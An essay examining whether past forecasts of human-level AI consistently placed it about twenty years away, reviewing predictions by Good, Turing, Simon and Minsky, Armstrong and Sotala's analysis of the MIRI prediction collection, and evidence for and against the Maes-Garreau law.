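# Is human-level AI always about twenty years away? The fixed horizon in past predictions

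## The early predictions and the two claims made about them

Human-level artificial intelligence is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a human can. Researchers have published forecasts of its arrival since the 1950s, when the field was new, and many of these put it about fifteen to twenty-five years after the date of writing. The pioneers' dates passed, and later writers made similar forecasts with later dates. This led to the suspicion, partly a joke and partly a serious complaint about method, that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, and that the number reflects the habits of forecasters more than the state of the machines.

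Writers define AI differently. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, use the term to mean a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance". Some early forecasters meant a machine well beyond that level, and others meant a much less capable one. In *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki table of predictions, a forecast about a five-minute typed conversation is two rows above a forecast of a machine more intelligent than any person. Anyone looking for a pattern in such a list first has to check what each forecast was about.

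### Horizon and predicted date

People often confuse a forecast's predicted date with its horizon. The predicted date is the calendar year the forecaster names, and the horizon is the number of years from the forecast to that date. Someone who predicted in 1970 that an event would happen in 2000 had a horizon of thirty years. If he had repeated that prediction in 1990, his horizon would have been ten years. To keep a horizon of thirty years, he would have had to change the date to 2020.

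I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, pushed back his predictions for machine intelligence over time. In a December 1958 lecture sponsored by IBM, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that developing "a really useful" artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". He expected that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a year for that explosion. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that would far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the century. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, gave a later date for the ultraintelligent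 machine.

| Year of forecast | What Good forecast | Predicted date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 | 24 years (14 to 34) |

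Good's predicted date hardly changed between 1959 and 1962, so his horizon shrank by about the number of years that had passed. Over the next eight years, the date moved sixteen years later. The three single-year guesses were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, all between fifteen and twenty-five.

The early predictions look less tidy with their conditions included. Good's 1959 guess of twenty years assumed that a useful artificial brain would be built within a hundred years, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he meant a 60 per cent chance, and twenty years was his median estimate if it was built. Then he gave it a 30 per cent chance (60 per cent of one half) of arriving by 1979. If the factor of 1 1/2 stands for one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, his odds would reach even only after about thirty years, in 1989. A list that records "twenty years" for Good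 in 1959 therefore makes him look more confident than he was. In 1962 he again allowed that he might be wrong, and that the world might have to settle for machines useful mainly for retrieving information.

A forecaster who keeps a fixed horizon has to move the predicted date one year later every year. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, is the usual example of someone who keeps the date fixed instead. Popular accounts credit him with naming 2029 and sticking to it. For a forecaster who said 2029 in 1999 and still says it in 2026, the horizon has shrunk from thirty years to three. Kurzweil has published more than one date, however. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2023, 2049 and 2059 in his entry for 2001, but not 2029, so whether he has kept to one date depends on the milestone.

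Predicted dates can also move closer. According to the same wiki, Elon Musk said in May 2022 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029, and in November 2023 he predicted an AI smarter than the smartest human in three years. His horizon had dropped from seven years to three in eighteen months, for what sounds like a harder target.

### The best-known early predictions

The earliest forecast on most lists, Alan Turing's, was not about human-level AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer and tries to work out which is which. He believed that in "about fifty years' time" a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator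 would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. *Timeline of AI timelines* restates this as a forecast of answers "indistinguishable" from a human's, which is a much stronger claim, because the interrogator would then be right only half the time.

Turing's forecast came true more than twenty years late. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that the language model GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, passed in 49.7 per cent of games on a public website. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they ran a controlled version with five-minute conversations, in which participants took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and actual humans for human 67 per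 cent of the time. Participants in both tests talked to one partner at a time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they used Turing's original three-party arrangement. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it over the real human 73 per cent of the time.

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent in the same experiment, so Turing's bar of 30 per cent was evidently not very high. Jones and Bergen report that participants in the 2023 test judged mainly by linguistic style and by social and emotional traits, and relied little on intelligence. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, points out that Turing offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. Turing's forecast also looked fifty years ahead, which makes it a poor example of the habit of predicting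 human-level AI in twenty years.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most people who quote the line cite a 1965 book, which makes the predicted date 1985. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, checked the original sources and traced the sentence to 1960, which makes the predicted date 1980 (Muehlhauser 2016).

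The sentence also reads differently in the context of its paragraph. Simon was asking how people and machines would divide up the work, and he answered with the principle of comparative advantage, that each party should do what it is relatively best at. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level AI at all.

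Simon's list of jobs that people would still do may be consistent with a forecast of human-level machines by 1980. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so it can leave work for people even where machines are better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still benefits from leaving him the typing. Simon himself distinguished what machines could do "technologically", the subject of his famous sentence, from what would pay "economically", the subject of his list. His paragraph does rule out the popular version, in which he announced the end of human work. It also leaves some doubt about how literally he meant "any work", since several items on the list, such as non-routine problem-solving, look like things he thought would be hard for machines. The sentence is evidence of a twenty-year forecast, but weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

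Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research at MIT, made two forecasts whose wording is well documented, and Muehlhauser quotes both. In 1961 Minsky wrote that machines might surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The length of a generation is not fixed, but twenty-five or thirty years would give a date in the 1990s, at or just beyond the upper edge of the band.

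A third forecast is far better known, but Minsky said he never made it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Minsky vehemently denied the quotation. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the words "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent considerable time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

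Muehlhauser lists plain errors in Darrach's article that give independent reason to distrust it. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed Shakey could roam the moon for months when, by another historian's account, it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky's own account of his 1970 views is also questionable. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981, after the early optimism had collapsed. Looking back in the 1980s or 1990s, he had some reason to remember being cautious. Even so, a disputed quotation from such a careless article should not appear in a list of predictions as Minsky's own. Darrach's report that other researchers, asked about Minsky's timetable,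 commonly said "give us 15 years" does not belong there either, though it would be useful evidence from a more reliable source.

The early forecasts gave various horizons, including twenty years. Turing's was fifty years, for something short of human-level AI. Simon's was twenty years, with some ambiguity. Minsky's was a generation, and Good's ranged from sixteen to twenty-four years.

### Two claims about the pattern

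Later writers have made two claims about forecasts like these. The first, the fixed-horizon pattern, is that predictions cluster about fifteen to twenty-five years ahead regardless of when people make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a collection of published predictions in which Armstrong and colleagues reported a strong tendency of this kind.

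The rival claim is the Maes-Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, formulated it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and Joel Garreau, who wrote *Radical Evolution*. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology give dates within the predictor's own lifetime. For AI, this would mean that people expect it to arrive in time to save them from death. Armstrong and colleagues also looked for this effect and found no evidence of it.

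The two claims differ on whether a forecast should depend on the forecaster's age. Under the fixed-horizon pattern, forecasters aged thirty and seventy should both predict human-level AI in about twenty years. Under the Maes-Garreau law, the younger one's date could be fifty years away, while the older one's should be within about fifteen. For a forecaster in late middle age, with about twenty-five years left to live, the claims predict nearly the same thing, so a single forecast from such a person cannot distinguish them. Minsky was 33 when he wrote "within our lifetime" in 1961, and he died in 2016, so machines could have taken fifty-five years and still met his prediction. A date that late would fit the Maes-Garreau law but fall far outside the twenty-year band.

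The fixed-horizon pattern combines two claims, which people who repeat the joke rarely separate. The first is that forecasts cluster, meaning that if you pool them all, a large share of their horizons fall in one band. The second is that this band stays in the same place as the decades pass. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose eighty of a hundred forecasts date from 2000 to 2012, and most of those eighty give a horizon of around twenty years. The pooled count will peak at twenty, but you can learn almost nothing from it about what people expected in 1965 or 1985. Now suppose that in every decade the median forecast is twenty years away, while individual forecasts range from five years to a hundred. The horizon is constant, but the forecasts don't cluster.

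"Always twenty years away" implies that the predicted horizon stays constant over time, which a count of pooled horizons cannot establish. Showing that requires forecasts from different decades, preferably from comparable people answering comparable questions. The early predictions are of limited help. Simon and Minsky wrote within seven years of each other, so their agreement is at most a sign of clustering in the 1960s. Good forecast more than once, but his guesses span only eleven years and he changed what he was forecasting.

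A forecast is informative about when AI will arrive only if the forecaster would have said something different had the evidence been different. If people are equally likely to say "twenty years" whether human-level AI is five years away or eighty, their forecasts should not change anyone's estimate, even if fifty of them agree. Real forecasters are presumably more responsive than that, and the weight their agreement deserves depends on how much their forecasts change with the evidence.

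## The case that forecasters settle on about twenty years

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI concluded that, to some extent, published forecasts do put human-level AI about twenty years away. They also thought the forecasts of their own day looked so much like older, failed ones that nobody should put much trust in them.

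They worked from a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Wang and Potter searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions. They counted almost any claim about the future of AI, including philosophical arguments that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI, or something Armstrong could turn into one.

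### How 95 statements became 95 years

Few forecasters had given a year with a 50 per cent chance attached, so Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, which he and Sotala call the "median" estimate. He used the 50 per cent year if a forecaster gave one, and the midpoint, rounded down, if the forecaster gave a range. For a survey of experts he used the median expert's answer, so a poll of many researchers counts once, the same as one journalist's guess. He left dates for partial AI or superintelligent AI unchanged, because the list held few of either, in roughly equal numbers.

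The midpoint rule can matter a great deal. Armstrong had to decide whether a phrase like "within fifty years" meant a range or a deadline. The phrase gives a horizon of 25 years, inside the famous band, if read as a range, and 50 years if read as a deadline. Armstrong and Sotala don't report how many of the 95 predictions depended on such a choice.

Armstrong called some of his choices arbitrary, and in *AI timeline prediction data* he released the collection both with and without his medians so that other people could make their own. He asked them to decide on their criteria before they started. The collection includes his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by it.

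Armstrong did not sort the forecasts by what each forecaster meant by AI. When an audience member asked about this after his 2012 talk *How We’re Predicting AI*, he said he had kept anything close to human-level AI, because he had so little data that splitting it into categories would have let him say even less. That is reasonable, but it means the pooled horizons are for different kinds of AI.

### What the counts show

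Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the forecasts as expert because the forecaster had a background in AI research, software development or a similar field. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and amateurs. Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the others. Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity as a hint that the two groups were guessing in the same way. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison rests on a spreadsheet error, and both Armstrong and Sotala accept this. The pooled figure, 34 of 95 forecasts (36 per cent) in that ten-year band, doesn't depend on the labels.

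Some accounts give a higher share, which comes from *AI timeline predictions*, a post Armstrong published in August 2012, a few months before the paper. He left out the twelve forecasts more than 75 years ahead. Of the remaining 83, 40 per cent fell at 15 to 25 years and half fell at 15 to 30. The smaller total accounts for most of the rise. There is a case for leaving out the distant forecasts, because Armstrong noticed that early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, while recent ones were more likely to say "in a century or two", which may be closer to a refusal than to a date.

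In the post, Armstrong tested a different stereotype, that any new technology is always twenty to thirty years away. The counts did not fit it very well, and he remarked that fifteen to twenty-five years would fit better. By the time of the paper, that band had become the folk theory under test, although it had come from the same data. In any collection of forecasts, some ten-year band has to hold the most. If horizons were spread evenly over fifty years, every ten-year band would hold 20 per cent. The 36 per cent found in the fullest band is well above that, but it is weaker evidence of clustering than it would be if somebody had named the band in advance.

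Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer to place AI in that range, which seems about right. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues reported a "strong tendency" based on the same 95 forecasts and the same share of just over a third.

Nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside the band, which Armstrong and Sotala stress as much as the clustering. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years, and in 2014 Armstrong and colleagues put the standard deviation at 26 years, even after dropping every date beyond 2100. They saw no sign that the dates were converging and thought the forecasts were "little better than random guesses".

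A fixed horizon would itself produce some of this scatter, however, because the 26 years appears to describe predicted dates, not horizons. If forecasters had written at an even rate from 1950 to 2012 and all had said "twenty years", their dates would run from 1970 to 2032, with a standard deviation of about 18 years. The spread of dates is therefore a poor measure of how much experts disagreed at any one time. Measuring that would require comparing forecasts from the same few years.

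### Why experts might do badly at this task

None of this shows that the forecasters were wrong to say twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala's reason for distrusting them comes from psychology. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to reconcile two bodies of research, one in which experts made poor judgements and another in which they were impressively good. He argued that the difference lay partly in the task. Armstrong and Sotala reproduce his list of ten pairs of task features, and these six apply most clearly to AI dates:

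| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Dating human-level AI (as of 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable | None until the date arrives, often decades later |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Nobody had built such a machine |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts | Possible, but few forecasters tried |
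| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available | Many dates rest on the forecaster's feeling |
| Experts agree on what they see | Experts disagree on what they see | Dates fifty years apart are common |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |

The AI forecaster has a clear advantage only in the last row. Armstrong and Sotala put most weight on feedback. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right, and can adjust. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 1990 had to wait twenty years to find out the prediction was wrong, and by then had time for perhaps one more attempt. Larrick and Feiler, in the handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people learn even from prompt feedback only if the task is predictable.

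Armstrong and Sotala also argue from the disagreement among experts. People listen to experts because training and experience are supposed to give them insight. If two groups of experts with much the same training reach opposite conclusions, their training can't have produced those conclusions, and an outsider has no good way to choose between the groups. This goes a little too far, since training can narrow the range of sensible answers without settling on one. But when the answers still differ by half a century, training hasn't narrowed them by much.

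The table doesn't show how much harder AI is to predict than other things, or how accurate anyone should expect a forecast to be, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of 2014 discussion notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is a reason to have less confidence in forecasts, but it doesn't show how much less. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of this kind, came to a milder view than "random guesses". Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says that such forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

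The features in the table also seem to be no help in deciding which forecaster to believe. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues looked at the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. Its organisers, among them Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked for ten people and two months. They expected a significant advance on at least one problem such as getting machines to use language or to improve themselves. They had direct experience of what computers could do, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field in 1965 and predicted that its optimism would fade. Judged by qualifications and methods, the Dartmouth group should have been far more reliable than Dreyfus, but they were badly wrong and he was largely right. The proposal planned a summer's work and gave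 no date for human-level AI, so it is not a timeline forecast like those in the database, but it does show that experience and sensible methods offered little protection against error in this field.

### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", work that will succeed if enough people put in enough hours, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had yet. People predict grind fairly well, at least when they are not running the project themselves. In his talk, Armstrong gave the example of the next Michael Bay blockbuster, whose release date anyone can estimate from how long earlier films took and how late they ran. No similar method exists for the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when it will be proved. AI is arguably even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least know what statement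 they have to prove.

Many AI forecasts treat a problem that needs new insight as if it only needed steady work. They usually start with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The forecaster estimates when computers will match some property of the brain, such as its number of connections or its operations per second, and uses that year as the date for AI. The arithmetic may be sound, and Moore's law did hold up well for decades, but the forecaster has predicted only the hardware, which is the easier part to predict. The forecaster still has to explain how anyone will get from a fast enough computer to a thinking one, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing.

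They make an exception for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Its proponents have broken the project into stages and argued that each stage needs mostly hard work. But when Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Armstrong's, simulated the arrival date under three scenarios, the probability was spread over the whole century. Armstrong told his audience that if the best-argued forecast has error bars of about a hundred years, a forecast with less support can't deserve shorter ones.

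The strength of this argument depends on whether AI needs insight at all, and a forecaster may reasonably think it doesn't. Armstrong and Sotala grant that this view is reasonable, but they want the forecaster to argue for it.

### Why twenty years in particular

Poor feedback can explain why forecasts are bad, but not why they would be bad in the same direction. People with no information could just as well scatter their dates evenly between five years and a hundred. Armstrong and Sotala report a folk explanation based on incentives. A forecaster who says twenty years gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong.

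Bostrom (2014) gives the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence*. He writes that the expected arrival date of human-level AI has receded by one year per year since the 1940s, and that two decades is a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. It is close enough to hold attention but leaves time for a series of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Shorter horizons are harder to defend, because a technology that will transform the world in five or ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will do so within fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. He adds that twenty years may be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage a wrong prediction can do to their reputation.

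Even if Bostrom is right about how people arrive at twenty years, part of the process is sound. His remark about prototypes describes ordinary evidence. A forecaster in 1965 or 1995 who saw nothing resembling a human-level machine in any laboratory, and so ruled out the next ten years, was reasoning well. That gives a lower limit to the horizon. The wish for attention and the wish to avoid embarrassment are what would keep the horizon from being much longer than that limit, and only they amount to bias.

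The argument about careers also fits some forecasters better than others. A forecaster of 45 who says twenty years will be close to retirement when the date comes, but one of 30 will be 50 and probably still at work. Simon was in his mid-forties when he made his twenty-year forecast. He was still an active researcher when the twenty years ended in 1980, and people have quoted the forecast against him ever since, so the long horizon did little to protect his reputation.

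The reading-group notes question whether twenty years is the best date for a purely self-interested forecaster. They raise the concern that it is too easy to invent an incentive to explain whatever people predict. One reader compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, who also want to make an impact and keep a defensible position. He had never seen an economist make an explicit forecast more than ten years ahead, and he thought of five years as long-term. In his view, economists make many short-term forecasts and later emphasise the ones that came true. This is one reader's impression, but it suggests that similar incentives can produce quite different horizons. Armstrong's original explanation was about a range of twenty to thirty years, and it fitted that range equally well.

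Incentives may still play some part. The evidence is that they would produce a bump in the predictions roughly where one appears, but several other factors would produce the same bump.

### From failed forecasts to current ones

The most important claim in the paper concerns forecasts that had already failed. By 2012 the dates of fifteen forecasts in the collection had passed, and most of the fifteen came from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. When Armstrong and Sotala graphed the horizons of those fifteen, the result looked very similar to the graphs for the whole collection. From this they concluded that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

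1. Premise: every forecast whose date had passed by 2012 was wrong.
2. Premise: forecasts still open in 2012 have much the same distribution of horizons as the failed ones.
3. Premise: forecasters with good information would be unlikely to end up with the same horizons as earlier forecasters who lacked it.
4. Conclusion: recent forecasters probably reach their dates in much the same way as the earlier ones did.
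5. Premise: the earlier way of reaching dates was faulty, and nothing has happened since to correct it.
6. Conclusion: recent forecasts probably contain the same errors.

Armstrong states the idea about information most forcefully in his blog post, where he calls it "extraordinarily unlikely" that unbiased and well-informed modern experts would reproduce their predecessors' distribution exactly. In the paper, he and Sotala say only that it is "not unlikely" that recent forecasts share the old errors. Their main reason for thinking that nothing has corrected these errors is the theory about feedback. A field can improve its forecasts by learning from its mistakes only if they come to light quickly enough.

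The similarity between recent and older forecasts is stronger evidence of a shared habit for people who started out with little idea when AI would come. Suppose that, before seeing the data, you thought recent forecasters were equally likely to have real information or to share the old habit. If they share the habit, their horizons should almost certainly look like the old ones. If they have information, their horizons will look like the old ones only if AI happens to be about as far away as forecasters have usually said. If you thought AI could be anywhere from 5 to 100 years away, with every year equally likely, you would give that about one chance in ten, and the similarity would shift the odds from even to about ten to one in favour of the habit. If you already had independent reasons to put a 40 per cent chance on twenty years or so, the odds would move only to about five to two.

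The calculation also assumes that the resemblance is real, and fifteen forecasts are too few to be confident about that. If a third of them, or five, fell in the band, the true share for forecasts of that type could lie anywhere between about 12 and 62 per cent. Armstrong and Sotala judged the resemblance by looking at the graphs and reported no statistical test. Some similarity was also automatic, because the graphs for the whole collection included the fifteen failures. However, Armstrong and colleagues did say in 2014 that failed forecasts look little different from those whose dates still lay in the future.

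The early forecasts also pose a problem, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if it named an earlier year. A 1985 forecast with a forty-year horizon would not be among the failures, even if it was mistaken. Armstrong thought this made little difference, because nobody in the collection had given a horizon of more than fifty years before the 1990s. He explained that early doubters mostly said AI was impossible and gave no date, so the graph shows only the people hopeful enough to name a year.

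The fifteen failures also all depend on the same event, so when it is late, every forecast that named an earlier year fails together. Even a careful forecaster who names the year by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening expects to see that year pass without it half the time. The run of failures therefore shows that the pioneers were too optimistic about one difficult project, but it is much weaker evidence that their method of forecasting was worthless.

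A comment under the 2012 blog post *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* also supports Armstrong and Sotala. The commenter, who had looked through the collected forecasts, had the impression that forecasters very rarely cited each other and that many of the dates were individual guesses. If forecasters had simply copied one another, their agreement might change with fashion. People who guess separately and still give similar answers probably have something in common, perhaps a habit of mind or the sensible observation that no prototype exists yet.

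Even if the whole inference holds, it doesn't show that AI will arrive later than people say. Bostrom makes the same point about the early failures. He attributes them to technical problems that were harder than the pioneers foresaw, and says they don't show how hard the remaining problems are. Asked after his talk whether he expected AI to come later than commonly thought, Armstrong said that people should widen their uncertainty in both directions, since a crucial insight might come tomorrow. His own 80 per cent range at the time, in 2012, was roughly 5 to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112.

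## The case that forecasters place AI within their own lifetimes

People who hope that technology will save them from dying have a motive to expect it within their lifetimes. The Maes-Garreau law began as an observation about such people, who were waiting for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's consciousness from a brain to a computer. Later writers applied the law to human-level AI, where the evidence for it is much weaker.

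### Maes's talk

In June 1993 Pattie Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria. The surviving account is in *Flesh and Machines*, a book by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had supervised her postdoctoral work. Brooks wrote that Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and plotted the dates they gave along with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two matched for each person, so the technology would arrive just in time for them.

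According to Kelly (2007) in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can now check how many people were on her chart or how closely the years matched. The festival programme, Ars Electronica's *The 8th Day* (1993), confirms the setting. It lists Maes on a panel called "The Desire for Immortality" on the morning of 16 June, and with Brooks on a panel about robots that afternoon. Brooks says he attended the conference in a longer extract from his book, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). The contents list in Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) has only one article by Maes, "Building Artificial Creatures", and nothing under the title of the talk.

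The organisers also printed an admission from another member of the immortality panel, Larry Yaeger of Apple. He said he had taken up artificial life because he wanted to copy his consciousness into a computer just before he died and "live on inside the chips". Yaeger gave no date, so his statement doesn't count as a prediction, but he openly held the wish that Maes described.

Even if Brooks remembered the chart accurately, it might not support his conclusion. If most of the people on it were between 40 and 50 in 1993, they would turn 70 between 2013 and 2023. Their predicted dates would fall in the same decade if they had all said "in twenty to thirty years" without considering their own deaths. To rule this out, Maes would have needed people of very different ages, with the oldest giving the earliest dates. Brooks's account suggests that she matched the years person by person, but he gives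 no ages.

### Kelly's law and Kelly's count

Kelly explains that Maes's colleagues cared about AI because they expected the first superhuman AI to develop uploading almost immediately, so anyone who lived to see that AI could go on living indefinitely. They called the AI's arrival the Singularity, because nobody could imagine what would happen afterwards. The colleagues who counted on this were all men, and Maes suspected that women might want it less, since pregnancy and birth give them a more physical way to copy themselves.

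Joel Garreau, a journalist, noticed the same hope while reporting for *Radical Evolution*. He extended the idea beyond uploading, suggesting that people tend to place any technology that seems plausibly achievable within their own lifespan. Kelly combined the two observations and defined the "Maes-Garreau Point" as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. For someone with thirty years left to live, that point is twenty-nine years away. Under his law, most favourable predictions fall no later than that point.

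Kelly then tried to replace the lost data. With a researcher's help, he collected all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates. Half of the predictions placed the Singularity before the forecaster's own death, assuming he would live to 100. Half is hardly "most", and the assumption is generous, since it gives a 45-year-old forecaster another 55 years. Assuming a more ordinary lifespan could only lower the share.

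Whether Ray Kurzweil's prediction fits the law depends on how long he is assumed to live. He predicts the Singularity for 2045, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* reports that he kept that date in his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045. His prediction fits the law well if he lives to 100, because it falls three years before his death, but if he dies at 80, it falls seventeen years too late.

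Kelly also pointed to a convergence around 2040. Most baby boomers, born around 1950, should be dead by then, and it was the average predicted date for the Singularity. He added that forecasters expected China's economy to overtake America's and the world's population to peak around 2040. This is the weakest part of his case. Eighty years after 1950 is 2030, ten years too early. Population forecasts are based on birth and death rates, and it is hard to see how the forecasters' hopes of survival could have influenced them. Kelly admitted that he had not researched other kinds of prediction to confirm the general law.

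### Before death, or just before it

The weak reading of the law is that people predict AI will arrive before they die, and the strong reading is that they predict it will arrive shortly before they die. Kelly's formal wording fits the weak reading, but he describes the dates given by Maes's colleagues as clustering right before their expected deaths, which fits the strong one.

Armstrong at first rejected the law based on a guess about the forecasters' ages, which he believed the MIRI collection did not record. He reasoned that most of them were probably not in their fifties or sixties, so most must have expected AI well before they died. Sotala then pointed out that the ages were in a file Armstrong was not using, and did the analysis himself.

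For the weak reading, Sotala assumed that every forecaster would die at 80. Of the 65 forecasts he could use, 31 put AI before the forecaster's death and 34 put it after. Some forecasters had made several predictions, so he also counted only the earliest from each person. That left 46, of which 19 (41 per cent) fell within the forecaster's lifetime. Neither count supports the claim that most people expect to live to see human-level AI.

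A large majority would not have proved much either. A forecaster of 40 who expects to live to 80 will place AI within his lifetime if he picks any horizon shorter than forty years, whatever his reasons for choosing it. For a fairer comparison, one reader suggested pairing the ages and predictions at random and seeing how many dates still fell within a lifetime. Sotala judged by eye that the real data looked roughly like the random pairings.

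The strong reading is easier to test because it is more specific. Sotala subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the year they predicted for AI. Zero means that AI arrives in the forecaster's expected year of death, and a negative number means that it arrives earlier. Of his 37 results, one per forecaster, six (16 per cent) were within five years of zero. Armstrong and Sotala's paper used 55 predictions, of which twelve (22 per cent) were within five years of zero, and concluded that the evidence does not support the law.

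In Sotala's figures, the predicted dates for AI range from 41 years before the forecaster's expected death to 184 years after it. The median is two years after, but more than half of the 37 predictions miss the expected year of death by nineteen years or more, so the law describes individual forecasters poorly. A group of mostly middle-aged people who commonly predict AI in "twenty or thirty years" will have a median gap near zero even if none of them considers their own lifespan.

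The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that people die at 80. With death at 75, nine of the 37 would fall within five years of it. At 70, the age Maes used, it would be eight, and at 85 it would be seven. None of these reaches a quarter. (The counts are approximate, because Sotala gave forecasters who were already past 80 no further years to live.)

Nine of the 37 forecasts fall in the forecaster's last ten years of life or year of death, compared with three in the ten years before that and five in the ten years after. This modest bump could support the law, but nobody proposed that window before seeing the numbers, so it deserves the same suspicion as the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year band that Armstrong drew from his own data. Armstrong also suggested that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to place AI just within their lifetimes, though he thought the effect was very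 weak.

### Does the horizon shrink with age?

If people choose dates to match their lifespans, as the Maes-Garreau law claims, the forecast horizon should get a year shorter for each additional year of the forecaster's age. Testing for this is better than counting forecasts that fall near the forecaster's expected year of death, because the law and the fixed-horizon pattern predict similar dates for forecasters in late middle age.

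| Age at the time of the forecast | Horizon if AI arrives at death, at 80 | Fixed horizon | When AI arrives under the fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 20 years | 30 years before death |
| 45 | 35 years | 20 years | 15 years before death |
| 55 | 25 years | 20 years | 5 years before death |
| 60 | 20 years | 20 years | The year of death |
| 70 | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years after death |

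A 55-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects it when he is 75, which is within five years of his death whether he dies at 70 or 80. His forecast fits both the strong reading of the law and the fixed horizon, so even a hundred like it would not help us choose between them. Forecasts from younger and older people are useful because the two hypotheses imply different dates for them.

Sotala plotted his figures against age and found that younger forecasters were more likely to place AI within their lifetimes. This counts against the strong reading, as the table shows. If forecasters base their dates on their own lifespans, young and old alike should place AI close to their deaths, and the plot should be flat. If they all use the same horizon, younger forecasters will expect to live to see AI and older ones won't.

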